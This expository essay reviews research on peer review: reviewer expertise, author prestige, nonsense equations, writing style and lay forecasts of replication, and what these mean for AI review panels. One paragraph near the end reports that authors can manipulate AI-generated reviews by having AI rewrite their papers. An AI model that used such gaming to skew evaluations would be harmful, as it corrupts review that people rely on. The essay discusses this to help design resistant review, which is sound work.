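Extra strictness distorts a ranking only when it affects some proposals more than others, and in practice some proposals will reach closer reviewers than others. Boudreau and colleagues' estimate implies that if two equally good proposals go to reviewers at the 10th and 90th percentiles of distance, the second will score about 0.7 points higher for that reason alone. An organiser who finds specialists for only some papers therefore gives an advantage to the papers that outsiders review.

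Boudreau and colleagues also ranked the proposals using only the scores of the closest evaluators. This moved proposals an average of 31.8 places from their positions in the ranking based on all evaluators. That is a large change, since two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. But using any small group of evaluators, whatever they knew, would have changed the order considerably because individual scores are so noisy.

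To separate knowledge from noise, Boudreau and colleagues adjusted the scores for each expert's general strictness and the effect of distance. After this adjustment, the experts' ranking of the best proposals differed more from the less expert evaluators' ranking. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a sign that experts see fine differences between good proposals. This is weak evidence because nobody knew which proposals were better, so the experts' ranking may have been different without being more accurate.

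Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators who knew a proposal's subject well marked it down for novelty about as much as those who knew the subject less well. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in a published paper, and the most novel fifth of proposals received lower scores. This matters for AI research, where panels regularly see combinations of methods that nobody has tried before.

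In other respects the experiment is quite different from AI peer review. The proposals described ideas without results, so the evaluators had no analysis to check. The evaluators were all accomplished medical researchers, and Boudreau and colleagues compare the differences in their expertise to those between subfields of one science, so the nearest parallel is an AI researcher reviewing work from another subfield. If the same pattern holds there, people who train language models will score an interpretability paper higher than people who use its method will. The experiment can't show how a statistician or a layperson would score the paper.

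### Information and favouritism

Reviewers often know whose work they are reading, and those who know the subject are more likely to know the applicant. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary reviews, where reviewers could see the applicants' names. They used 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, each read by two scientists who did not confer. The reviewers rated their own expertise on the topic, and about 90% said the topic was in their general area of research or closer.

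Even within this narrow range, reviewers who considered themselves more expert were harsher. The difference between the most and least expert was 0.84 points on a five-point scale. This seems to agree with the medical-school experiment, but most of these reviewers scored only one application, so the analysis can't rule out that people who are sure of their own expertise are stricter about everything. The medical-school experiment could rule this out because each evaluator scored 15 proposals at different distances from their own expertise.

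Expertise made less difference to the score when the reviewer or the applicant was senior, and senior applicants generally received better scores. Gallo and colleagues suggest that reviewers excuse weaknesses in an application when they know the applicant's earlier work. This could be deference, or it could be sound reasoning, since someone who has finished difficult projects before may well do so again.

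The economist Danielle Li studied this question at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees know the applicants' names and discuss the applications. Applicants did better if committee members had cited their work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li tries to separate two possible reasons for this. Committee members may favour research like their own, or they may know more about it and so judge its quality better. Favouritism alone would weaken the link between funding and quality, while better information would strengthen it.

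She concluded that both information and bias affected decisions, and that the benefit of the information slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. According to Gallo and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the study, committees' use of these connections raised the correlation between funding decisions and quality by 30%. This is some of the best evidence that knowing the subject makes judgements more valid as well as different.

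But Li measured quality by later citations. The same mistake can sway both the committee and the people who later cite the work, as with the misleading heat-map figure, and the committee's decision will then look like good judgement.

Closeness helped applicants at the NIH but hurt them in the other two studies. Knowing the applicant's name can't fully explain the difference, because Gallo and colleagues' reviewers knew it too. How Li measured closeness probably matters more. A reviewer who has cited someone has usually found their work useful, whereas two researchers who share keywords may be strangers or may think little of each other. A committee member who admires an applicant can also win over colleagues in the discussion, which reviewers who work alone can't do.

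### Adding someone who knows the method

Scores don't show whether reviewers have found a paper's flaws. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, studied this more directly with an experiment at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. The journal normally sends a paper to two clinical reviewers who know its subject. For a random half of the papers, the editors added a reviewer with expertise in statistics. About two-thirds of these added reviewers had no medical degree, so they understood the statistics but often didn't know the disease being studied.

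Two raters, who did not know which papers had received the extra review, scored the first and last versions of 115 papers on 36 aspects of quality, each worth up to five points. The first versions averaged 84.5 points out of 180. Papers reviewed only by clinicians gained about 4.6 points. Papers that also had a statistical reviewer gained 9.1 points, or 11.3 if the clinicians had also received a checklist. Cobo and colleagues estimated the effect of the statistical reviewer at 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 6.7.

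Cobo and colleagues' interval looks too narrow. They give the standard deviation of the improvements as 6.4 points, and with 115 papers the usual formula gives an interval of about 3.2 to 7.8. The effect is still clearly above zero, but the estimate is much less precise than reported. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 review of such trials, combined their trial with an earlier one by the same team at the same journal and reports a gain of 0.58 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.98.

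Cobo and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem. Half the papers had two reviewers and the other half had three, so the improvement could have come from the statistician's knowledge or simply from another careful reader. The largest gain was in the description of quantitative methods, which suggests that expertise mattered. But organisation and style also improved, and almost any extra reader could have helped with those.

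A larger trial has the same problem. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews by involving librarians and information specialists* (Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to add a search expert to the peer review of systematic reviews, which are papers that summarise all the published research on a medical question. These papers can miss important studies if the database search was poor, and clinicians may not notice. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* (2025) reports the results. The trial covered 400 manuscripts at *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine*, and the editors invited a librarian or information specialist to review a random half.

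Adding a search expert as a reviewer did not measurably improve the revised papers. The share that described their searches adequately was 4.4 percentage points higher with the expert, but the confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 10.7. The risk that the searches were biased was almost the same in both groups, though the interval, from −13.7 to 14.6 points, was wide enough that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. However, four months after the trial, the journals had rejected 98 papers in the group with a search expert and 70 in the other, a difference of 13.8 percentage points.

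The search experts may have found serious faults that the other reviewers had missed, but an extra reviewer of any kind could have had much the same effect. Suppose a journal rejects a paper whenever any reviewer raises a serious objection, and that two ordinary reviewers lead it to reject 35% of papers. If they object independently and equally often, each objects to about 19%. A third reviewer no more perceptive than the first two would raise the rejection rate to 48%, an increase of almost 13 points. Real editors weigh objections against one another, so this is only an illustration, but the increase is close to the trial's result.

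To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of adding a reviewer, a journal would have to give every paper a third reviewer and decide at random whether that person is a methods expert or another reviewer of the usual kind. Neither trial did this. An AI conference could do it quite easily with interpretability papers by randomly assigning each paper's last reviewer from either specialists in the method or the general pool. It would also need someone to check afterwards whether the reviewers' objections were correct.

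The checklist made no measurable difference in the Spanish trial, but a checklist can work in other conditions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) tested early-career researchers who had some training and an online checklist. They detected poor reporting of clinical trials more accurately than the journals' usual reviewers did. Their task was to notice missing information, which requires less knowledge than deciding whether the information given is wrong.

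### Errors planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of the faults a reviewer ought to find in an ordinary paper, but researchers can deliberately add faults and count how many reviewers notice. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average, and 16% mentioned none.

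In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported a larger study, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers read three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and only slightly more in the next two, even though some of them were trained in between. The error they noticed most often was biased assignment of patients to treatments, which more than 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

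These numbers probably understate what reviewers can see, because someone who has found one fatal error may not bother to list the rest. The studies can't show how much knowledge of the subject helps, because they did not compare specialists with outsiders on the same paper. They do show that reviewers whom a leading journal considers qualified can overlook most of the major errors in a paper, so a specialist might also miss an error that a non-specialist missed.

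A panel can still reject bad papers if its members overlook different things. Suppose that each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing any particular error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three reviewers notices it is then

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 0.64

If the paper has nine such errors, the panel is almost certain to notice at least one, but a paper with a single fatal error has a 36% chance of getting through. These figures assume that reviewers miss errors independently, which may overstate the panel's chance of catching an error, because people who have never used a method may all miss the same one. A careful paper with a single mistake in an unfamiliar part of the method is therefore a greater danger for a panel judging AI methods than a careless paper.

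### Filtering and ranking

Gallo and colleagues' data seem to show that reviewers recognise poor work more easily than good work. The researchers treated an average score in the top 15% as good enough for funding. Each application's two reviewers agreed it deserved funding in only about a third of the top cases, but agreed it didn't in more than 80% of the rest. Pairs with more expertise did no better.

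On this evidence, reviewers agree about rejections mainly because they reject most applications, which explains most of that contrast. The percentages imply that each reviewer gave a fundable score to about 18% of applications. Two reviewers scoring independently at that rate would both reject 67% of all applications and both approve 3%, so they would agree on about 79% of the lower group and 21% of the top group. The real reviewers exceeded those chance levels by only two or three percentage points for the lower group and by 12 to 14 for the top group.

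The Spanish journal provides better evidence of filtering. The 16 papers it rejected after review had started out 15 points lower on the quality scale than the papers it accepted, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The raters had not reviewed the papers for the journal, but they knew which ones it had rejected, and that may have influenced their scores.

Boudreau reviewed experiments on peer review in 2026 and concluded that who the reviewers are and what they know affect their judgements more than most changes to the procedure do. Journals and funders have tried many changes that altered how people behaved but had little effect on reviewers' verdicts.

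In his account, reviewers must judge new knowledge using existing knowledge, so they have the least to rely on near the frontier of a field, where much interpretability research lies. His conclusion about filtering gives some support for letting non-specialists on AI panels reject papers with many visible faults, but much less for letting them choose the best of those that remain.

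## Which indirect signs of quality are informative, and which mislead?

Rejecting papers for their visible faults works only if those faults usually come with others that a non-specialist can't see. How often this happens depends on what connects the visible faults to the hidden ones. A small sample makes a result less reliable for statistical reasons, whoever ran the study. A famous author is a good sign only if people who have done good work tend to do it again. Readers have long taken precise, fluent writing as a sign of care because producing it used to require care.

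### Numbers that anyone can read

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, tested how much someone can learn about a study from its features, without reading its argument. They gathered 131 psychology and economics experiments that other teams had repeated. The repeat succeeded in 56 cases, meaning it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. For each study they recorded as many features as they could, including sample size, paper length, how the participants were paid and how senior the authors were.

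They then trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many small decision trees. One tree might divide the studies by sample size, then divide each group by the kind of effect. The model was right about 70% of the time on studies outside its training data, compared with 57% for predicting failure every time. It correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. No model could be right every time, because a repeat can miss a real effect by chance, and Altmejd and colleagues think the highest achievable accuracy is probably below 90%.

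The most useful features were the size of the original effect, its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) and the study's estimated power to detect it. These three contain largely the same information, and arithmetic explains much of their usefulness. Suppose a study finds an effect with a p-value of 0.05, and the true effect is as large as the one it measured. A repeat with the same number of participants is as likely to find a slightly smaller effect as a slightly larger one, so it will reach significance only half the time. If the original p-value was 0.005, the chance is 80%, and at 0.001 it is 91%. In practice, published effects tend to be too large, and in these data the repeats found effects about half the size of the originals on average.

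Experiments also replicated less often when they tested an interaction, an effect that depends on a second variable, such as a drug that works better in women than in men. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other effects. Altmejd and colleagues suggest that researchers who find no general effect often go on to report one in part of the data, but add that the replications may have been too small to detect interactions. A non-specialist can be similarly wary of an AI method that helps on only a few tasks, if the authors seem to have picked those tasks after seeing the results.

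The team registered the model's predictions for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before another project repeated them, and 15 of the predictions were right. That is the same accuracy as before, but 13 of the experiments replicated, so guessing that all of them would replicate was nearly as good. The model would also be a poor filter, because a cut-off low enough to reject fewer than 10% of replicable studies would let through almost 70% of those that don't replicate.

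The data included no AI studies, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to AI research, although the arithmetic behind it does. A reviewer who knows nothing about a method can still see how many test items the authors used, how often they repeated the experiment, and whether the improvement is larger than the differences between runs.

These features predict whether a result will replicate, which in AI can be very different from whether it is right. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, points out that a model can beat its rivals every time because test items leaked into its training data, or because nobody tuned the rivals properly. A real improvement can also fail to replicate if the benchmark is too small.

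Hullman separates checks of integrity, such as rerunning a paper's code, from judgements of scientific value. A non-specialist can act on a failed check, but a paper that passes may still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence.

She also used a model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much it would help a reviewer to know that a result was significant or that an exact repeat had succeeded. Either sign helped in judging whether the effect was large compared with the noise, but not whether it ran in the reported direction. A panel therefore has to know which of these it wants to judge before it relies on either sign.

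A sign of quality may also be useless because reviewers don't check it. Many scientists now preregister their studies, meaning they publish an analysis plan before collecting the data. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. Any other reviewers who gave credit for preregistration probably did so without checking that the authors had followed the plan.

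### The author's name

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on reputation in computer science, run at a conference on web search and data mining. The experimenters randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see who had written each paper. All 500 papers went to both groups, usually to two reviewers from each. The reviewers were computer scientists, so the setting is fairly close to AI research.

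Tomkins and colleagues tested whether reviewers who saw authors' names reviewed certain authors more positively than blind reviewers' scores would predict. The odds of a positive review were 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, which would raise a paper's chance of a positive review from 30% to 47%. The odds were 1.58 times as high for authors from a top-50 university and 1.63 times as high for famous authors, defined as those with at least 100 papers and at least three at earlier WSDM conferences.

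Part of that difference may reflect real quality. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' average score to hold quality constant, but two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If famous authors write better papers and two noisy scores miss part of the difference, the analysis will count that part as bias. The reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured top institutions. *The role of author identities in peer review*, a later study of the same question, refers to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

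Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided these problems by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. A finance journal invited about 2,000 researchers to review the paper without telling them who had written it. Those who agreed then received a copy that named Smith, Inoua or nobody. (The journal sent almost 1,300 other invitations that did name an author, but the table leaves those reviewers out.)

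| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each row rests on a little over 100 reviews, and chance can't plausibly explain gaps of this size. The reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. It is hard to defend the higher marks for figures as a sensible inference from his record, because the reviewers could see the figures themselves. Huber and colleagues compare the pattern to the *halo effect*, in which a good first impression raises people's ratings of everything else.

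That study tested one finance paper with an extreme contrast between two authors, and other studies have found weaker effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment in which 899 professors of public health each rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' listed country from a poor one to a rich one made the professors more likely to recommend one of the four abstracts to a colleague. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the change had no detectable effect on how strong the professors thought the evidence was.

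Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) summarises a study in which hiding authors' names only slightly reduced the advantage of prestigious authors, while reviewers of the same paper disagreed more. The greater disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers judged worse, because a shared preference for famous names would have made them agree more when names were visible.

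Should a reader who has nothing better go by the name anyway? In principle, yes. If well-known authors write better papers on average, someone with a poor grasp of a paper will make fewer mistakes by leaning on that average than by trusting their own impression. Statisticians have a standard formula for how far to lean. If the reader's impression has reliability ρ, the best estimate of the paper's quality is

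ρ × (own impression) + (1 − ρ) × (average quality of papers by authors with this reputation)

For the blind reviewers at WSDM, ρ was about 0.38, so the appropriate weight on reputation would be about 0.62, compared with 1 for a reader who understood nothing.

This reasoning goes wrong on a panel. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of four such reviewers has a reliability of 0.71, so reputation should get a weight of only 0.29. But if each reviewer has already factored in reputation, their average still gives it a weight of 0.62, more than twice as much as it should. A panel that wants to use reputation would do better to hide the names from its reviewers and have the chair factor it in once, at the end.

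The chair would still need to know how much better well-known authors' papers are, and none of these experiments measured that. Altmejd and colleagues remark that their model could leave out the authors' seniority and gender while losing only a little accuracy. This suggests that, at least in social science experiments, seniority seems to add little to what a reader can learn from the numbers.

Judging by reputation also disadvantages people who don't have one yet. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles where reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences chose their own review rules, so something else about them could explain the difference.

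### Equations, brain science and polished prose

Kimmo Eriksson, a pure mathematician who moved into social science, thought that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. To test this, Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. They rated two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one on how islanders share the food they catch and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. He chose one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence made no sense in either abstract.

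On average, people rated an abstract 4.7 points higher with the equation than without. The increase was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among those with degrees in other subjects, such as education. People who had studied mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower with the equation, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Only 16 people had medical degrees, too few to draw a conclusion. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read fewer.

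The science graduates did not need to know anything about fishing or prisons to avoid being swayed by the equation. Eriksson assumes that their mathematical training protected them, though he admits that he didn't test this and that the groups may have differed in other ways. If he is right, a physicist or economist on an AI panel would be harder to impress with irrelevant mathematics than a lawyer would. But the equations in an interpretability paper are usually correct and relevant, and a physicist who can follow every line may still not know whether they support the conclusion.

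Four years earlier, Deena Weisberg and colleagues reported a similar effect with neuroscience. They gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, and added irrelevant remarks about the brain to half of them. The remarks made the explanations more satisfying to laypeople, especially the circular ones. Students on a neuroscience course were also swayed. Neuroscience experts were not, and according to Eriksson, some of them liked the explanations less with the remarks. A reviewer with a little training in a subject may therefore be as easily impressed by irrelevant technical detail as one with none.

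Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the effect of the wording again in 2015 with other students. Pictures of the brain seem to have much less effect. An earlier study had found that a brain image made an article more convincing, but Robert Michael and colleagues found little or no effect when they repeated it in 2013, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. This is mildly reassuring about heat maps, because it suggests that a colourful picture may not persuade people by itself. But the result may not apply to heat maps, because researchers offer them as evidence and the brain images were only decoration.

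Writing style is a subtler sign than an equation that doesn't belong. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied it in three large archives of preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. They measured how complex the writing was by reversing a standard score of reading ease, named after Rudolf Flesch:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

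This score rises far more with long words than with long sentences, and it does not measure whether the text is clear. Kusumegi and colleagues measured quality by whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if an AI model had probably helped to write them. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in AI research, in the scores that reviewers gave the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

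One study concludes that complex AI-written language often disguises weak work. But reviewers marked these papers down, so the language can't have disguised the weakness very well. The reviewers may have noticed the weak work despite the prose, or they may have recognised the style and disliked it. The data can't separate these explanations, because the study measures quality by the reviewers' verdicts. Either way, a non-specialist who takes elaborate writing as a good sign will now be wrong about many papers.

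Some of the reversal could also come from the method used to detect AI assistance, which compares the words in an abstract with those that GPT-3.5, an early model, uses when it rewrites one. Kusumegi and colleagues say this method almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily. The papers it catches therefore probably come from less careful authors. AI models have improved much since June 2024, so the pattern may have changed, but good prose has become even easier to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that reviewers who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on the authors' pedigree and institution.

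### Judges with an official list

American judges have worked from an official list of signs since 1993, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that federal judges must decide whether scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested that they consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the technique gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. It said the list was not definitive. Many state courts later adopted similar rules.

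A judge can find out about publication and acceptance without understanding the science, but needs some substantive judgement to apply the criteria of testability and error rates. In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues reported a survey of 400 state judges, most of whom welcomed the role of gatekeeper. Only about 5% showed a clear understanding of testability in the sense the Court intended, and 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other criteria.

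Someone who can't explain an idea may still be able to use it, so testing people on actual evidence is more informative than asking them to explain. In research published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of a study that an expert wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about one that had no control group, failed to separate two possible causes, or had an experimenter who knew which group each participant was in. The judges were no more likely to admit the sound version than the flawed ones.

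These judges were laypeople in science and had no preparation for the task, so scientists from other fields would probably do better. The result is still a warning for anyone who writes standards for AI auditors. For example, a standard might require that a test for dangerous capabilities have a known error rate. An auditor could mark this requirement as met after finding an error rate in the developer's report, without checking whether it counts dangerous models that passed the test, safe models that failed it, or both.

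### When authors know what reviewers look for

Publishing a list of signs can also make them less informative, because authors learn what to put in their papers. Suppose authors release code with 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones. Finding code then doubles the odds that a paper is sound, so a reviewer who began at even odds should now put the probability at 67%. Once authors learn that reviewers look for code, the shares might rise to 95% and 85%. Finding code would then multiply the odds by only 1.12, raising the probability from 50% to 53%.

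Whether this does harm depends on what authors have to do to get the sign. Altmejd and colleagues point out that if journals used their model, researchers who wanted a higher predicted chance of replication could collect larger samples, which would also make their findings more reliable. But longer papers also replicated less often in their data. Authors could cut a few pages without improving the research, and length would gradually stop predicting replication.

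Even honest authors may put their effort in the wrong place. Hullman draws on a standard result in economics, that employees will neglect the parts of their work that their employer can't measure and so doesn't reward. In her example, reviewers favour results that stay the same across many versions of an analysis, so authors avoid methods that work very well in some conditions and badly in others. She thinks such a rule might have discouraged early work on language models. Authors would also have a say in which versions to include, so a high share of agreeing versions doesn't mean the claim is probably true.

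Conferences are starting to use AI reviewers, which could check every paper for dozens of indirect signs of quality. Hullman cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues showing that authors can influence AI-generated reviews by using AI to rewrite their papers. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to stop using these reviews until someone shows that the reviews resist such gaming. Hullman replies that no system based on indirect signs will resist it. She wants developers to state what each sign is supposed to indicate, when it will mislead, and how authors are likely to adapt to it.

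A human panel could do the same with its own list. It can also make a sign harder to fake by checking a few cases at random. For example, a conference could run the released code for one paper in ten, which takes computing time but little knowledge of the method. Authors who had posted broken code to please the reviewers would then risk being caught.

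## Can non-specialists predict which findings will hold up?

Altmejd and colleagues' model used a few features of a study to predict whether its result would replicate. Researchers have also asked people to make such predictions, which is the best available test of how well reviewers judge validity. After a forecaster commits to an answer, another team repeats the study with new data, often within a few years. Unlike a citation count, the outcome doesn't depend on how many readers the original paper persuaded.

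### What a correct forecast is worth

Most of these studies, like Altmejd and colleagues, count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Forecasters answer yes or no, or give a probability of success, which counts as correct if it is above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that didn't.

Their scores depend heavily on which findings the organisers chose. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the findings and says yes to a random 80% of them. If a share r of the findings replicates, the forecaster will on average be right this often:

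0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)

Someone who randomly predicts "will replicate" for 80% of findings can expect to be right 60% of the time if two-thirds of the findings replicate, 44% if 40% do, and 20% if none do. A raw accuracy score therefore means little without comparing it to the score for giving the same answer every time.

Replications can be wrong too. The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find better ways of assessing published research. Tyner and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 151 of SCORE's 274 attempts (55%) succeeded by the usual criterion. The rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging success. López-Nicolás (2026) studied these methods numerically in *Evaluation of replication success* and concluded that one original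 study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a finding holds.

This noise makes forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose a replication gives the right verdict 90% of the time and a forecaster is right about the underlying truth 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases, so the forecaster will score 74%.

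A successful replication also establishes only part of a finding's validity. SCORE's researchers checked some claims in other ways, by rerunning the original analysis on the original data and by having other analysts choose their own methods. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues) reports only modest correlations between the results of these checks. Someone good at predicting replications may still fail to notice that a conclusion depends on one unusual choice of analysis.

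### Short descriptions and original papers

*Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) provides the best-known evidence in favour of lay forecasts. In the study, 233 people without a PhD in psychology predicted whether 27 prominent social-science findings would replicate. Each person read short plain-language descriptions, written by experts, of the research question, the method and the result. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. A second group, who also learned how strong the original evidence was, were right 67% of the time.

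The second group saw the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, with a phrase explaining it. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the effect exists divided by their probability if it doesn't, like the ratios in Goldman's argument about counting experts. The researchers would label a factor of 4.6, for example, "moderate evidence". A reader who began at even odds should then give the effect a probability of 82%.

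About 52% of the findings replicated, so always saying yes would have been right for 14 of the 27. The first group scored the equivalent of about 16 correct answers, and the second group about 18. The second group could have gained its extra two answers without judging the studies, by saying yes to large Bayes factors and no to small ones. The first group didn't have Bayes factors, so its small advantage over always saying yes probably came from a sense of which claims about human behaviour are plausible.

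In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) tried the same task without expert-written descriptions. They recruited 405 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them extracts from 89 psychology papers whose findings other teams had already tried to replicate. About 50 people read each paper's title, abstract and section on how one of its experiments worked. The researchers removed the results from that section to keep it short and spare readers the statistics.

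The workers took the task seriously. They gave the correct number of participants in 92% of responses and largely agreed on which sentence of an abstract stated the main finding. But their forecasts were almost useless. The average forecast favoured replication for all 89 studies, and the lowest was 58%, although only 36 had replicated. The forecasts were right for 40% of the studies, while predicting that none would replicate would have been right for 60%.

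Readers who were equally overoptimistic about every study could still rank the studies correctly, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether studies with higher average forecasts replicated more often. The rank correlation was −0.18, not significantly different from zero. With 89 studies, a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to just above zero, so these readers had at best a very slight ability to rank the studies.

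People were most optimistic about the studies they felt they understood. When they said the main claim was clear, they gave the study an average 74% chance of replicating, but it had replicated in only 32% of those cases. When they had no idea what the claim was, they gave it a 61% chance, and it had replicated in 52% of cases. When Wang and colleagues compared whole studies instead of single responses, the link between clarity and optimism held up, but the link between clarity and failure to replicate was not significant and may be specific to these papers.

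### Why one group did better

The missing results may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but not all of it, because Hoogeveen and colleagues' first group didn't see the strength of the evidence either and still did slightly better than giving the same answer every time.

Who wrote the description probably matters more. An expert who condenses a paper into a paragraph has already found the main claim, removed the jargon and worked out what the measurements mean. In Hoogeveen and colleagues' study, 72% of participants said they understood all 27 descriptions, but only 26% of the responses in the later study reported a clear understanding of the abstract. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the detailed account of procedures in the original text made the studies look more rigorous to laypeople. A review panel reads abstracts written by the papers' own authors, who want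 their claims to sound convincing.

The choice of studies may matter just as much. Hoogeveen and colleagues took their findings from two replication projects in which researchers answering surveys had classified 86% and 67% of findings correctly. In the project that supplied the 89 papers, researchers classified only 58% correctly. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) reports that the psychologists' survey forecasts for that project did not correlate significantly with the outcomes. The outcomes in that project were hard for almost everyone to predict, so the online workers' failure is weaker evidence against laypeople than it first appears.

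The readers differed too. Just over half of Hoogeveen and colleagues' participants were first-year students at the University of Amsterdam, who may be better at reading about psychology than the average online worker. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign readers to see either an expert's summary or the original text of the same studies.

### Undergraduates and young researchers

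Neither of those studies gave laypeople and researchers the same test. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups on 100 claims about human behaviour in the pandemic, such as whether Americans' political affiliation affected their social distancing.

The 88 "beginners" were undergraduates at an American university who had taken an average of 1.7 courses in statistics or research methods. The 98 "experienced" participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, had an average of eight publications and scored nearly twice as high as the beginners on a quiz about statistics and research practice. Marcoci and colleagues defined experience as practice in judging social science, and neither group had expertise in all the topics. The study therefore mostly compares two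 kinds of non-specialist, and Marcoci and colleagues warn against applying the results to the general public.

Participants made private estimates, discussed their reasons and estimated again, which is a form of structured elicitation. Other teams then ran 29 replications with enough data to be informative, and 19 succeeded. Someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The table shows how often the participants were right.

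| Forecasts | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, individually | 68% | 69% |
| Experienced participants, individually | 64% | 61% |
| Beginners, pooled by group | 59% | 66% |
| Experienced participants, pooled by group | 69% | 64% |

After discussion, the beginners' individual forecasts were eight points ahead of the experienced groups'. That lead is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis includes only the 24 replications that met a stricter standard. Before discussion, the experienced groups were ten points ahead. With so many possible comparisons and so few claims, neither lead is good evidence that one group is better.

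On Marcoci and colleagues' main measure of accuracy, a forecast of 70% earns 0.7 if the claim replicates and 0.3 if it doesn't. After discussion, beginners averaged 0.58 and experienced participants 0.57, with no significant difference. Someone who knew only that 66% of the claims would replicate, and gave every claim that chance, would have averaged 0.55, so neither group did much better. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and with 29 claims neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

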